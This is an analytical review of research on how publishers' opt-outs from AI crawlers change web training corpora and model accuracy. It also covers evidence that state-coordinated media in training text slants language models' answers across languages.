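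Publishers can also lose readers when they block AI crawlers. Zhao and Berman (2025), in *Strategic Response of News Publishers to Generative AI*, compared large newspapers that had blocked AI crawlers with those that had not yet done so or never did. Weekly visits fell by about 7% within six weeks of blocking. A panel that recorded only human browsing showed a similar fall, though with more uncertainty. Sites that exist only to reach readers therefore have a strong reason to stay open to crawlers. Newspapers also have a reason to reconsider blocking, and some unblocked crawlers in 2024.

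### What happened to the text

Premise 2 is about the text that developers collect, and outsiders can test it only on public corpora. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti studied FineWeb, an English corpus made from Common Crawl's archive by removing duplicates and page clutter. Each FineWeb release comes from one crawl, so they could compare text from different times. They used the first release from 2020 and one from 2025, each with more than 170 billion tokens.

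| Share of FineWeb text | 2020 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Outlets with a high factual rating | 0.46% | 0.26% |
| "Hyperpartisan right" content | 19.3% | 24.8% |
| "Hyperpartisan left" content | 18.9% | 22.4% |
| Domains with strongly partisan audiences, left and right together | 27.7% | 31.0% |

Every row changes in the direction we would expect if premise 2 were true, but the rows can't all be shares of the same total. Home pages, shops and hobby sites make up much of any web crawl, so partisan sites can't have supplied close to 40% of everything in FineWeb. The three lower rows are presumably shares of the text from sites with a known political position, but Bouchaud and Ramaciotti don't state the denominator. They also don't explain why the second and third rows add up to 47% in 2025 when the last row, which also describes hyperpartisan text, is 31%.

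The paper's growth figures are harder to reconcile. In the results, the combined share for partisan audiences grows by 12.1% relative to its starting value. The discussion reports growth of 54.6% for left-wing domains and 43.5% for right-wing ones, and a fall of 11.3% for balanced domains. Some of the difference may arise because the discussion compares the periods before and after 2023, while the results compare two single releases.

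The lower figure is easier to believe. Applying the skew formula to the measured refusal rates of balanced and partisan domains raises a partisan share of 27.7% to about 30.4%, close to the 31.0% that Bouchaud and Ramaciotti found. Blocking alone would produce growth of around 50% only if about half of the balanced domains withdrew, but just 18.5% refused GPTBot. The fall in high-factual news is also about the expected size. If 48% of those outlets' text disappeared, matching the share of reputable sites that refuse CCBot, 0.46% would fall to roughly 0.24%.

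A good match in size doesn't establish the cause, and Bouchaud and Ramaciotti say explicitly that they don't infer one. Their comparison starts more than three years before GPTBot was introduced. In the meantime, publishers may have added paywalls, Common Crawl may have visited different pages, and other kinds of text may have grown. A better test would follow individual outlets from early 2023 to see whether the amount of text from those that blocked CCBot fell more than the amount from similar outlets that didn't. The data for this test exist because FineWeb records each page's address.

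Common Crawl's separate news archive may also have changed. In *Infini-News*, Lazzaroni, Lasser and Solovev (2026) processed the whole archive, about 1.36 billion articles from August 2016 to April 2026. Monthly volume drops noticeably from around mid-2023, when many news publishers began to disallow CCBot. Lazzaroni and colleagues warn that the later years may underrepresent outlets that block the crawler. Like Bouchaud and Ramaciotti, they did not compare individual outlets and make no causal claim. The archive had also already peaked in November 2022, well before OpenAI announced GPTBot.

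Volume in that archive is an imperfect measure of how much news it contains. *Comparison of Common Crawl News & GDELT* (2026) reports that Nike's website alone contributed more than 92,000 "articles" in six months.

### How much reliable text is at stake

A share of 0.46% seems tiny for high-quality journalism, because news is a large part of what crawlers collect. According to *Data, Data Everywhere* (2024), news articles, blogs and the home pages of organisations, products and people together make up more than 65% of the documents in a web crawl. In C4, an older corpus made from Common Crawl, "News and Media" made up 13% of the tokens, by a count that the Reuters Institute cites, although that category included Wikipedia. Most news text must therefore come from outlets that MBFC doesn't rate or doesn't rate highly.

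Bouchaud and Ramaciotti took 3,668 outlets from MBFC's list, while the archive that Lazzaroni and colleagues processed includes more than 100,000 domains. An accurate local paper or a good trade magazine may have no rating. The fall from 0.46% to 0.26% therefore applies only to one well-known set of outlets. It does not mean the corpus lost 43% of its reliable text, since encyclopedias, universities and government agencies publish reliable text too.

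In the last row of the table, "hyperpartisan" describes who shares a domain's pages, not what the pages contain. To show how partisan text might bias a model, Bouchaud and Ramaciotti listed pairs of words that appear together unusually often in such text. On the right, these included "Jesus" with "God" and "President" with "Trump". On the left, they included "Student" with "Yale" and "Grants" with "NIH", the American agency that funds medical research. The left-wing pairs suggest that the left-wing group includes universities and research sites whose pages mostly Democrats share. More text from such sites would change the mix of subjects, but it wouldn't be an increase in propaganda.

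Bouchaud and Ramaciotti used a model built to rate educational quality to score 10,000 passages from every FineWeb release since 2015. The share of text that passed the usual threshold rose from an average of 8.3% before 2022 to 9.7% since then. This counts against the idea that blocking has left developers with poor text, but it is weak evidence about slant, because an educational passage can still take a side. Their sample of a billion tokens from all of Common Crawl also looked much like the web in general, as one would expect if any skew is confined to news and politics.

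### Counting sites or counting words

Sites that supply a lot of text block AI crawlers more often, so counting sites and counting words could give very different results. *Who sets the consent signal?* quotes figures from the audit by Longpre and colleagues, which found restrictive rules on 26.5% of the 2,000 domains with the most tokens, compared with 3.4% of a random sample of domains. *terms.txt* (2026) reports from the same audit that, by April 2024, robots.txt restrictions on AI crawlers covered just over 5% of all tokens in the corpora, but more than a quarter of those from the most actively maintained domains.

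Counting sites probably understates how much reliable text has been withdrawn, since large newspapers have enormous archives. It may also understate how much text misinformation sites have withdrawn, because a few of the most popular ones block crawlers too. Nobody has published the number of words each group withdrew. The FineWeb shares are based on tokens rather than sites, which is the best reason to take them seriously despite the problems with their denominators.

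Counts based on Common Crawl's own records also miss some withdrawals, because sites that block its crawler, CCBot, tend to drop out of the archive and therefore out of any list of domains taken from it. *Who sets the consent signal?* compared such a list for Slovakia with a random sample from the country's domain registry and found that the list missed about a third of the opt-outs.

### Old stock and new text

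The older releases of FineWeb are still available, and they contain a lot of text that its owners have since closed to crawlers. In FineWeb-Edu, a selection of FineWeb's most educational pages, more than 20% of the tokens collected before 2024 came from domains that by August 2025 refused Common Crawl access to those same pages. A model trained on all the releases can still learn from the older text how vaccines work or what caused the First World War.

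The skew therefore mainly affects text about recent events. Almost everything a crawler can collect about an election in 2026 or a drug approved last spring was published after reputable outlets began to block crawlers, so there is little older text to offset the full difference in blocking rates. People with an agenda also have reason to publish a lot on these subjects, and fewer encyclopedias and textbooks cover them to provide balance.

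Older text may not stay available either. Bloomberg's *News Organizations Push Back Against Web Archive Used For AI* (2026) reported in April that CNN, NBC and USA Today were among 20 publishers that had opted out of Common Crawl's archive, and that their trade association had asked it to honour requests to remove their pages. Common Crawl says it obeys robots.txt and complies with removal requests made in good faith, but deletion has been slow. According to Tobitt, The Atlantic reported in November 2025 that articles from The New York Times and Danish publishers were still in the archive after Common Crawl had agreed to remove them. Its director replied that nobody there had ever called the process "instantaneous or complete". If the pages are deleted, a developer that starts from Common Crawl afterwards will face the skew on older subjects too.

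## Whether a model gets worse without the sites that opt out

If Common Crawl deleted the old articles of publishers that now block AI crawlers, new models would lose text that earlier models learned from. Fan, Sabolčec and colleagues (2025) simulated that loss in *Can Performant LLMs Be Ethical?* They removed sites that refuse AI crawlers from FineWeb-Edu, including their old pages, and trained models with and without the removed text. This directly tests premise 3, that copies and other sources don't make up for what reliable sites withdraw. The results mostly contradict the premise for general knowledge and give it more support in medicine. They provide little evidence about recent news.

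### Two ways to measure the gap

The researchers call a model compliant if its developer left out the sites that opted out. The data compliance gap is their term for the difference in test scores between a compliant model and one trained with those sites. Both models must have the same design, size and amount of training, so that only their training text differs. The gap also depends on those three factors and on the subject of the test, so a small gap for one model doesn't guarantee a small gap for another.

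The exact method is to train both models from scratch. To make the compliant corpus, Fan and colleagues dropped every site whose robots.txt in January 2025 blocked any of 11 AI crawlers, including GPTBot, CCBot and ClaudeBot, or blocked all crawlers. If a newspaper began blocking in 2023, they dropped its articles from 2015 too. This removed 8% of the tokens.

Each model had 1.5 billion weights and trained on 100 billion tokens. If the first model's training text was sampled in proportion to the corpus, about 8 billion of its tokens came from sites that had opted out. The compliant model trained on other text in place of those tokens. The experiment therefore tests the effect of changing the mix of text, not of having less of it. A shortage would matter more to a developer that already uses everything it can collect.

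The method that needs less computing adds the blocked text late. The researchers took a compliant model that had nearly finished training and completed several versions of it, either on compliant text alone or with one group of blocked sites restored (news, medicine, or maths and science). In the short version of the experiment, the model had trained on 90 billion tokens and had 10 billion to go. In the long version, it had trained on 1.6 trillion and had 100 billion to go. This imitates a developer that gets permission to use the text when training is almost over. It gives only an approximate gap, but the researchers had to run the long first stage only once.

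### Averages that barely moved

Fan and colleagues gave ten standard tests of general knowledge, language and common sense to the models trained from scratch. They also wrote a quiz about New York Times articles.

| Training text | Average of ten tests | Average without WinoGrande | New York Times quiz |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everything | 42.5% | 41.4% | 28.9% |
| Without sites that opted out | 42.8% | 41.1% | 27.5% |
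| Also without 1,158 news publishers | 42.6% | 41.4% | 27.3% |

The compliant model averaged 0.3 points higher than the model trained on everything across the ten tests, but this difference means little. It comes entirely from WinoGrande, a test of what a pronoun refers to, where the compliant model scored 57.5% and the other model scored 52.2%. Random guessing would give about 50%. On the other nine tests, the model trained on everything averaged 0.3 points higher, which also means little.

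For the third model, the researchers simulated every news publisher opting out by removing 1,158 publishers on a public list. This took out another 4% of the tokens, and the average score again hardly changed. (The ten scores printed for this model average 42.75%, which differs from the reported average by too little to matter.) Scores held steady even on questions about political claims and about facts that change over time, where one would expect newspapers to help most.

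"Every news publisher" is an overstatement, though. Common Crawl's news archive covers far more domains than that list, so many smaller outlets must have stayed in the corpus. The researchers think these smaller publishers compensate for the large ones that opted out. Their third model shows that the large and medium-sized publishers on one list aren't needed for these tests, as long as the local papers and trade magazines remain.

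### What the compliant models lost

Some losses don't show up in the averages. Fan and colleagues also used Pinocchio, a set of factual questions sorted by type. One type is claims that people altered to fool advanced language models, and the compliant model did worse on these. This result comes closest to what critics of blocking fear, because a model that accepts false claims more easily is less reliable even if it has learned as many facts. The researchers suggest that training on newspaper articles helps models reject such claims. But at least one of the two collections behind these questions draws on Wikipedia, so it isn't obvious why newspapers would make the difference.

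The compliant model also did worse on facts that come from tables, lists and databases. Pages about maths, science and medicine contain many such facts, and a lot of the large sites that opted out cover those subjects.

The loss was most consistent in medicine. The researchers restored nine blocked medical sites, including WebMD, Healthline and the research publisher BioMed Central, in the last stage of the long training run. The score on PubMedQA, a test built from biomedical research papers, rose from 61.4% to 63.0%. Restoring news or science sites instead left it between 61.2% and 61.6%, so the gain from medical sites is larger than the noise. In the short training run, however, the score fell from 57.4% to 57.0% when the medical sites were restored.

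On a second medical measure, Pinocchio's questions about public health and science, restoring the medical sites also helped more with longer training, adding 0.6 points in the short training run and 2.4 points in the long one. Fan and colleagues write that the Pinocchio gaps were generally less prominent with longer training, but in their table the medical gap grew. A model may need a lot of training before it can use specialist text at all, in which case short experiments would not reveal this kind of loss.

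Restoring ten blocked news sites, including the BBC, The Guardian and The New York Times, did not improve the score on a test built from Reuters articles, which went from 65.1% to 64.6% in the long training run. But there was a much smaller chance of detecting an effect from news, because the ten sites supplied about 1 billion tokens, compared with 10 billion from the medical sites. In the full corpus of 4.5 trillion tokens, restored news would have made up about one token in 4,500. All three restored groups together make up only about 3% of the text that the opt-outs removed, so most of the loss must come from sites too small to appear on any list of major publishers.

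### Questions only one newspaper could answer

The New York Times quiz comes closest to testing premise 3 on facts that first appeared in a blocked outlet. Fan and colleagues took 12,800 of the newspaper's articles from the full corpus and had another model, DeepSeek-R1, write 1,000 multiple-choice questions about details in them. The model trained on the full corpus answered 28.9% correctly, and the compliant model answered 27.5% correctly.

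Guessing among four options would score 25%. The compliant model's margin over guessing was more than a third smaller than the other model's, which was itself small. The two models differed by 14 questions out of 1,000, and chance alone could produce a gap that size.

Training longer on permitted text improved knowledge of the Times's own reporting more than adding a small amount of Times text did. A compliant model trained on 1.7 trillion tokens scored 30.2%, higher than a model trained with the Times but for far less time. Restoring the blocked news sites at the end of the longer run left the score nearly unchanged at 30.1%.

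Compliance also reduced copying, as publishers wanted. When the researchers gave the models the opening of a Times article, the compliant model reproduced shorter stretches of the original.

### Copies on sites that stay open

The loss is small partly because much of the text from sites that opt out remains in the training data. Fan and colleagues searched both corpora for documents that shared 50 consecutive words with pages from three blocked sites.

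| Blocked site | Share of documents with a matching passage, full corpus | Compliant corpus |
|---|---|---|
| New York Times | 0.354% | 0.267% |
| Medical Xpress | 0.702% | 0.637% |
| Stack Exchange | 0.539% | 0.348% |

For the Times, the share fell by only a quarter. Most of the documents containing its passages were on sites that had not opted out. One was a small Italian communications site that had republished an article about Google's quantum computing laboratory. Another was a news site that quoted an essay a billionaire wrote for the paper.

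Medical Xpress lost the least because it republishes material from elsewhere. Its story about a blood test for chronic fatigue syndrome was a Stanford University press release that an Australian health site had also posted. Its early report on a mysterious pneumonia in Wuhan came from the Associated Press, and a Jewish newspaper carried it too. On Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer sites, the passages that also appeared on other sites were mostly quotations, such as lines from Poe's "The Raven", so the answers themselves had no substitute elsewhere.

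Apart from the Times pieces, these copies are of press releases, wire stories and quotations, which are probably the text most likely to remain available after a site blocks crawlers. That is a guess from a handful of cases, because Fan and colleagues didn't compare original reporting with syndicated stories. They also didn't count copies of text from unreliable sites, so we can't tell from their figures which kind of text people copy more.

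They did classify the documents by format and subject. Most categories kept nearly the same share after the opt-outs, but the shares of news articles and of science and technology pages fell, while the share of personal blogs rose. The rise in blogs somewhat overstates the change, because some blogs reproduce Times articles. But a blogger may also cut an article, misreport it or surround it with hostile comments, and a search for 50 matching words counts all of these as copies.

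This kind of substitute could easily be lost. The Times did not agree to most of these copies, and the researchers consider them a flaw in their compliant corpus. They kept the copies only because they saw no practical way to find them all. A developer that also deleted the copies it could find would have more text to replace.

### Larger models and later events

Removing good text can hardly lower a model's test score if the model learned little of what the test covers. On CommonsenseQA, a five-option test, the model trained on everything scored 20.8%, when guessing gives 20%. On MMLU, a large set of four-option exam questions, all three models scored about 32%. DeepSeek-R1, a far larger model, answered 91.7% of the New York Times questions without seeing the articles. Fan and colleagues acknowledge that their models may be too small to show the gap, and that they couldn't reliably test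 mathematics and science beyond factual recall.

Small experiments may understate the value of missing text. *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* (2026) compares models trained on raw Common Crawl text with models trained on versions filtered for quality. Raw text gave better results only when the model was large enough and had trained for long enough. The comparison doesn't measure the compliance gap, because it tests quality filters rather than opt-outs. But it fits the medical scores, where restored text helped only in the longer training run.

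The experiment also has a problem with recent events that a larger model wouldn't solve. If a newspaper refused CCBot in September 2023, its articles from October 2023 were missing from both corpora, so comparing the two models can't detect their absence. The experiment mainly measures the value of older pages from sites that later refused crawlers, plus newer pages from sites that refuse other AI crawlers but admit CCBot.

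The test questions are also old. The Reuters test covers articles from 2021 onwards, and the political claims come from a 2022 dataset. Older facts have had years to spread to other sites, so the finding that other sources make up for blocked ones may not hold for recent events, where blocking should matter most.

All these tests also use questions with a right answer, so they would not detect a model that answered correctly but slanted its presentation of the facts towards one side, which is the effect researchers have looked for with state media.

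### Apertus, a large model that honoured the opt-outs

Several of the researchers behind the compliance-gap study also helped build Apertus, a pair of language models from EPFL, ETH Zurich and the Swiss National Supercomputing Centre that respects opt-outs. They therefore had an interest in finding that respecting opt-outs does a model little harm. The Apertus models have 8 billion and 70 billion weights and were trained on 15 trillion tokens, 150 times as many as the main runs in the compliance-gap study.

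In *Democratizing Open and Compliant LLMs for Global Language Environments*, Hernández-Cano, Hägele and colleagues (2025) ranked web domains by how much text each supplied, then checked robots.txt for opt-outs in the top million English domains and the top million in other languages. If a site refused any of the same AI crawlers in January 2025, they deleted its text from every crawl back to 2013. They kept sites whose robots.txt they could not obtain. The deletions shrank FineWeb-Edu from 4.9 to 4.5 trillion tokens (about 8%) and the multilingual corpus FineWeb-2 from 47 to 45 trillion (about 4%).

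How much data a developer loses depends on which crawler's opt-outs it honors. Of the English documents Apertus deleted, about 82% came from sites that refused GPTBot, but only 64% came from sites that refused CCBot, Common Crawl's crawler. A developer that relied on Common Crawl's own compliance with opt-outs would have kept roughly a third of the documents Apertus deleted.

The researchers compared Apertus with Meta's Llama, Alibaba's Qwen and the Allen Institute for AI's OLMo, which also has public training data. They used scores from before post-training.

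| Model | Language and common sense | Factual knowledge | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apertus 8B | 65.8% | 56.9% | 61.6% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 65.4% | 53.2% | 63.4% |
| OLMo 2 7B | 64.0% | 51.6% | 60.5% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 64.4% | 58.6% | 71.9% |
| Apertus 70B | 67.5% | 58.9% | 65.2% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 67.3% | 66.7% | 75.9% |
| OLMo 2 32B | 67.7% | 62.0% | 71.9% |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 69.8% | 72.5% | 83.3% |

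The smaller Apertus model is competitive. The larger one matches Llama on language but scores almost eight points lower on facts, and it also trails OLMo, which is less than half its size. This could mean that the compliance gap appears at scale, since only a large model has room for the rare facts that specialist publishers supply.

But it would be a mistake to blame opt-outs for much of the shortfall. The 70B model did worse than the 8B model on questions about Switzerland, 60.2% against 62.1%, and on the school science test ARC. The two trained on nearly the same text, so missing pages can't explain why the larger one scored lower. Apertus also differs from its rivals in other ways. About 40% of its training text is in languages other than English, and its developers removed the most toxic 5% of documents in the major languages and hid 2% of tokens during training to prevent memorisation.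 Measuring the effect of opt-outs would require training a second Apertus with the opted-out sites included, which nobody has done.

A year after the launch, Ibrahim (2026) reported in *One year on, has Swiss AI model Apertus lived up to the hype?* that Apertus had been downloaded more than four million times, but that weaknesses on key tasks still limited its competitiveness. According to Public AI's *With 1.5x the love, from Switzerland*, the developers have since made Apertus 1.5 by training the first version further, on 4 trillion more tokens for the 8B model and 2 trillion more for the 70B. It also handles images and sound. With these changes, any improvement over the first version would be little evidence about the effect of opt-outs.

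### Models trained only on openly licensed text

A stricter test is to use only text whose owners have explicitly given permission to copy and reuse it, rather than everything that robots.txt files don't block. *The Common Pile v0.1* (Kandpal, Lester and colleagues, 2025) collects eight terabytes of text that is either openly licensed or out of copyright. It includes research papers, computer code, court decisions, parliamentary debates, old books and Wikipedia. Commercial journalism is almost entirely absent, apart from a few news sites that publish under open licences.

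The collection also leaves out most of the unauthorised copies that reduced the loss in the compliance-gap study. Kandpal and colleagues rejected sources where they couldn't be confident that the real owner had granted the licence, because people often repost copyrighted work under a licence they had no right to grant.

They then trained Comma, a model with 7 billion weights, on 1 trillion tokens from a cleaned version of the collection. It beat models of the same size and training budget on more than half of the tests, and was strong on MMLU, school science and especially code. The models it was compared with dated from 2023 and 2024 and were trained on ordinary web text without regard to licences.

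In a smaller experiment that allowed a cleaner comparison, the researchers trained identical models on different corpora, each with 1.7 billion weights and 28 billion tokens of training text. The model trained on FineWeb, a general web corpus, did best on most tests, but the one trained on openly licensed text scored highest on MMLU and school science. Papers and encyclopedias can evidently replace much of the web as a source of the academic knowledge in those tests.

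Comma was weakest on tests of everyday common sense, especially HellaSwag, in which a model chooses the most likely continuation of a described scene. Kandpal and colleagues cite evidence that HellaSwag scores depend on training text from personal blogs, tutorials, and pages about hobbies and sport, which their collection mostly lacks. Fan's results fit this explanation, since the compliant corpus kept its blogs and all three models scored exactly 42.0% on HellaSwag. This ability seems to depend on the ordinary web rather than on large publishers.

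Openly licensed text might also make up for some of the medical loss. BioMed Central, one of the sites that Fan and colleagues had to remove, publishes open-access research, and Kandpal and colleagues gathered openly licensed medical papers from PubMed Central, the archive of the US National Library of Medicine. A developer could honour a website's robots.txt and still get some of the same articles from a library that offers them for reuse, but there is no such library for coverage of recent local events such as council meetings.

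Quantity is the main limit on this approach. To train a second Comma model on 2 trillion tokens, the researchers had to repeat some sources up to 16 times. The model still performed about as well as others trained with the same compute budget, but Qwen3 8B, which trained on 36 trillion tokens, beat it on most tests. Collections in other languages are smaller. *The German Commons* (2025) contains 154 billion tokens of openly licensed German text, about 1% of what Apertus trained on.

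## Whether agenda-driven text changes what a model says

The tests of compliant models measured accuracy, but premise 4 is also about slant. The strongest evidence on slant comes from six studies in a Nature paper by Waight and colleagues, five of them concerning China, which tested whether state control of the news changes commercial models' answers. Waight and colleagues traced what they call "state-coordinated media", meaning news that the government scripts or curates, whoever publishes it.

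### State phrases in the training text

The researchers began with two collections of articles. The first holds about 531,000 newspaper articles from 2012 to 2022 that several of the researchers had earlier traced to scripts from China's central government. Both party and commercial newspapers printed these scripts. The second holds about 199,000 articles from Xuexi Qiangguo, an app that teaches the political thought of Xi Jinping, China's leader.

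They compared both collections with the 189 million Chinese documents in CulturaX, an open training corpus made from Common Crawl's archive. Software scored each pair of documents on how many five-word sequences they shared, from 0 for none to 1 for identical texts. A score of at least 0.2 counted as a match. A web page that copies an article can still score low, because it also contains menus, adverts and other stories. When two research assistants read pairs that scored between 0.2 and 0.3, one judged 86% of them to involve copying and the other 95%.

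By this measure, 3.1 million documents matched, or 1.64% of the Chinese text, with much higher rates on political subjects. *The Impact of Government-Controlled Media on LLMs* (2026), a summary from Princeton SPIA, where one of the researchers works, gives the overall rate as 41 times that of Chinese Wikipedia. This overstates the difference because it compares state passages found on any site with pages from Wikipedia's own site. When the researchers searched for copied Wikipedia passages in the same way, 0.13% of documents matched, which makes the ratio about 12.

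Few of the matches are full reprints. The ten sites with the most matches include a biotech company, a machinery manufacturer and a site for reading fiction. Official wording seems to have spread through ordinary Chinese web pages, sometimes without anyone copying a particular article.

To find out whether commercial models had also trained on such text, Waight and colleagues tested them for signs of memorisation. They chose 1,000 twenty-word phrases that best distinguish state-coordinated documents from other Chinese web text, and a similar number typical of the other text. They gave each model the first ten words of a phrase and checked whether its continuation closely matched the rest. Three OpenAI models and two Anthropic models completed between 3% and almost 10% of the state phrases, a rate at least as high as for phrases typical of the other text.

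The state slogans were harder to guess than ordinary phrases. The researchers counted how many different endings each opening had in a sample of CulturaX, and only 6% of the state openings had a single ending, compared with 44% of the ordinary ones. A model could also have learned a slogan from an article that quotes it critically, but that is less likely for the three-sentence passages the models also reproduced from widely reprinted scripts. Commercial developers almost certainly trained on some of this text, but memorisation doesn't show how much of it they used or whether it changed any answers.

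### One model, three kinds of Chinese text

To test for an effect on answers, the researchers gave an existing model more training. They chose Llama 2 13B, a model with 13 billion weights that Meta had trained on very little Chinese, and made three versions of it. Each version trained on 64,000 examples from one of these sources:

- newspaper articles that the government had scripted
- unscripted articles from the same pool of state-controlled newspapers, matched by topic, year and length
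- ordinary Chinese web pages from CulturaX, matched by length, without any that resembled state-coordinated text

The researchers saved a copy of each version after every 6,400 examples and gave every copy the same brief post-training in English so that it could answer questions. Then they asked each copy 144 questions about China, in Chinese. GPT-4o compared each answer with the original model's and picked the one more favourable to China's government. If the extra training had no effect, GPT-4o would pick the new copy's answer about half the time.

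After 6,400 scripted examples, the new copy won almost 80% of the time. Training on unscripted news or web pages also made answers more favourable, but by less. When the researchers asked whether China is an autocracy, the original model and the web-page version both answered yes. The version trained on unscripted news answered no and described a hybrid system, while the version trained on scripted news answered no and called China a democracy. The pattern was less clear when the question was whether local elections are fair. The web-page version answered yes and described a multi-party system, while the version trained on unscripted news listed several problems.

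A win rate measures how often answers became more favourable, but not by how much, so the researchers also had GPT-4o rate each answer on its own. Scripted news again had the largest effect.

For premise 4, the differences between the three versions matter more than the 80%. Each version was trained on the same number of Chinese examples, so the differences must come from the kind of text. This is good evidence that the mix of sources can change a model's slant. But each version was trained on only one kind of text, while in the earlier example of skew, blocking raised the agenda-driven share from 10% to 19%. Nobody has tested whether a change of that size would have a noticeable effect.

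The experiment also differs from commercial training. One of Nature's referees objected that developers train much larger models, and that propaganda is a small fraction of the training text, mixed with neutral and critical writing. The researchers replied that the fraction isn't small on subjects such as China's leaders, but agreed that they couldn't reproduce what companies do. They also added the scripted articles late in their model's training, when new text tends to have more influence.

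Post-training mattered too. Translating the post-training examples into Chinese weakened the effect but didn't eliminate it. Repeating the experiment with Llama 3.1 8B, a newer model, produced the same overall pattern.

### The same questions in Chinese and English

The scripted news had the strongest effect when the questions were in Chinese. It also had an effect in Japanese and, less strongly, Korean, which both share some tokens with Chinese, and some effect in English. This suggested a way to test commercial models, because any that had learned from similar text should answer questions about China more favourably in Chinese than in English.

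Waight and colleagues tested this prediction on GPT-3.5 in November 2023. They asked each question in both languages and translated the answers so that nine research assistants could compare them without knowing the original language of each. For questions about China, the assistants picked the answer to the Chinese-language question as more favourable in 75.3% of comparisons. For other questions the figure was 52.8%, close to chance.

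The researchers then used AI models as judges to cover more questions and more models. The judges rated the Chinese answer about China as the more favourable one 68.8% of the time for Claude 3 Sonnet, 88.2% for the larger Claude 3 Opus, 72.6% for GPT-3.5 and 84.0% for GPT-4o. Correcting these results with a sample of human judgements changed them little. Several models also gave more favourable answers about Russia and North Korea in Chinese, but there was no clear pattern for the United States or Britain. A general tendency to be politer in Chinese would have produced a similar gap for every country.

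The comparison can't show which answer is closer to the truth. English text about China may also be slanted, and the same gap would appear if the English answers were too harsh.

The researchers next tested the models on questions from real users. They took 822 Chinese prompts that mention Xi or the Communist Party from WildChat, a public collection of ChatGPT conversations, and 130 questions from two Chinese question-and-answer sites. Every model again gave more favourable answers in Chinese.

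The researchers' counts imply that only about 1.7% of the Chinese conversations in WildChat concern Chinese politics. In about half of those, the user wanted a piece of writing, such as a school essay, where the teacher may expect official phrases. Only about 30% of the political conversations were requests for information or an opinion, where slant would do the most harm.

### Press freedom in 37 countries

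To find out whether China is a special case, the researchers also studied 37 other countries, each home to at least 70% of the world's speakers of its national language. Polish and Vietnamese meet that threshold, for example, but Spanish doesn't. They asked four models about 134 questions on each country's political system, institutions and leaders, in the national language and in English. The less press freedom a country had, as measured by an index from the campaign group Reporters Without Borders, the more often the answer in its own language was more favourable than the English one.

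This is a correlation, and countries with little press freedom also differ from others in many ways. Some alternative explanations fit poorly, though. When the researchers asked about the United States and China in the same 37 languages, the pattern mostly disappeared, so these languages don't produce warmer answers about every government. The number of speakers doesn't explain the pattern either. Icelandic and Estonian have few speakers and are spoken in countries with a free press, while Hindi and Vietnamese have many speakers and are spoken in countries with little press freedom.

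However, part of the correlation comes from the countries with the freest press. Some models were slightly harsher about those countries in the national language than in English. Waight and colleagues connect this with research suggesting that competition between news outlets creates demand for negative stories. Newspapers that criticise their government can therefore strengthen the correlation without any involvement from state media.

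### How strong the causal case is

The researchers argue that state influence on training text explains all six results better than any rival explanation, though they write that "no single piece of evidence is decisive on its own". State phrases appear in an open corpus, and commercial models have memorised some of them. Adding scripted news to a small model's training text makes its answers more favourable, mostly in Chinese, and commercial models show the same difference between languages. The researchers can't observe a commercial model trained without the state text.

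The most serious rival explanation is that ordinary Chinese writing also leans towards China's government. The Llama 2 experiment partly supports this, because ordinary web pages also made answers more favourable. But the state also influences what ordinary people write, and censorship removes criticism before crawlers can collect it. In one respect, censorship is more like blocking than scripted news is, because it removes text that would compete with the official view. If censorship accounts for much of the gap between Chinese and English answers, the findings are more relevant to blocking than they first appear. None of the six studies separates the effect of censorship from that of scripted news.

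Governments can also influence models by regulating the companies that make them. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model, answered more favourably about China than GPT-4o on 99% of the researchers' questions, but this is weak evidence about the effect of training data. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) point out in *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears* that comparing models by country of origin mixes the effects of training data, local regulation and the developer's choices in post-training. In their tests, Chinese models refused the same political request more often when it concerned China than when it concerned a foreign or fictional place. Comparing one model's answers in two languages avoids much of this problem, though a developer may have done more post-training in English than in Chinese.

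The models in the paper date from 2023 and 2024. Messing (2026), one of the researchers, reports that the main results hold for models that were current when the paper came out in May 2026. Across 38 countries, the correlation between press freedom and favourable answers was −0.89, where −1 would be a perfect straight-line relationship. Every model still gave more favourable answers about China's leaders and institutions in Chinese than in English. The newer models also completed far more of the state phrases, but larger models memorise more text of every kind, so this doesn't mean the state's share of training data has grown. The same team, Waight and colleagues, ran the original studies and the replication and has put both on an interactive website.

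The evidence makes it likely that the mix of text in a language can bias a commercial model's answers in that language. It is less certain that scripted news is the main cause.

### Vaccine schedules

The same mechanism can carry public health messages. In their side study of childhood vaccines, Waight and colleagues collected 1,128 official recommendations from 59 countries, each giving the age for one dose of one vaccine. They then asked three models at what age a child should receive each dose. They asked each question in the country's main language but didn't name the country.

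Most answers matched the American schedule, whatever the language. Where the national schedule differed from the American one on the age for a dose, the models gave the American age between 51% and 69% of the time. Answers matched the national schedule more often when more of the language's speakers lived in that country. GPT-4o gave the national age for an estimated 8% of these doses when 60% of speakers lived in the country, and 16.8% when 98% did.

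Like governments that script the news, health ministries publish standard wording that many other sites repeat, and some of it evidently reaches users. But the American schedule had much more influence, presumably because much more text repeats it. American health officials weren't trying to persuade parents in Croatia or Tanzania, but a parent there who followed the age in the American schedule could still depart from the local programme. The mix of sources can therefore make answers less useful even when every source is accurate and nobody is pushing an agenda.

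### Languages with little text

Waight and colleagues expect an institution to have the most influence when it produces much of the text on a subject, repeats the same phrases, and writes in a language that has little training text and few speakers elsewhere. In *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries*, Li, Haider and colleagues (2026) measured how much of each language's web text comes from state media. They searched FineWeb and the multilingual FineWeb-2 for pages from state outlets and collected 118 million articles in 114 languages.

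The researchers define state media as any outlet that a government owns, runs or heavily influences, so the term covers the BBC as well as Russia's RT. They used the State Media Monitor database to separate outlets whose editorial line the state controls from editorially independent ones.

| Language | Pages in FineWeb-2 | Share from state media | Share from controlled state media |
|---|---|---|---|
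| Uyghur | 166,000 | 17.8% | 10.4% |
| Turkmen | 238,000 | 8.3% | 5.2% |
| Belarusian | 2.1 million | 7.8% | 4.7% |
| Norwegian Nynorsk | 1.2 million | 7.7% | 0% |
| Khmer | 1.6 million | 6.8% | 5.8% |
| Arabic | 62 million | 5.3% | 4.4% |
| Russian | 699 million | 1.0% | 0.9% |
| Chinese | 636 million | 0.2% | under 0.2% |

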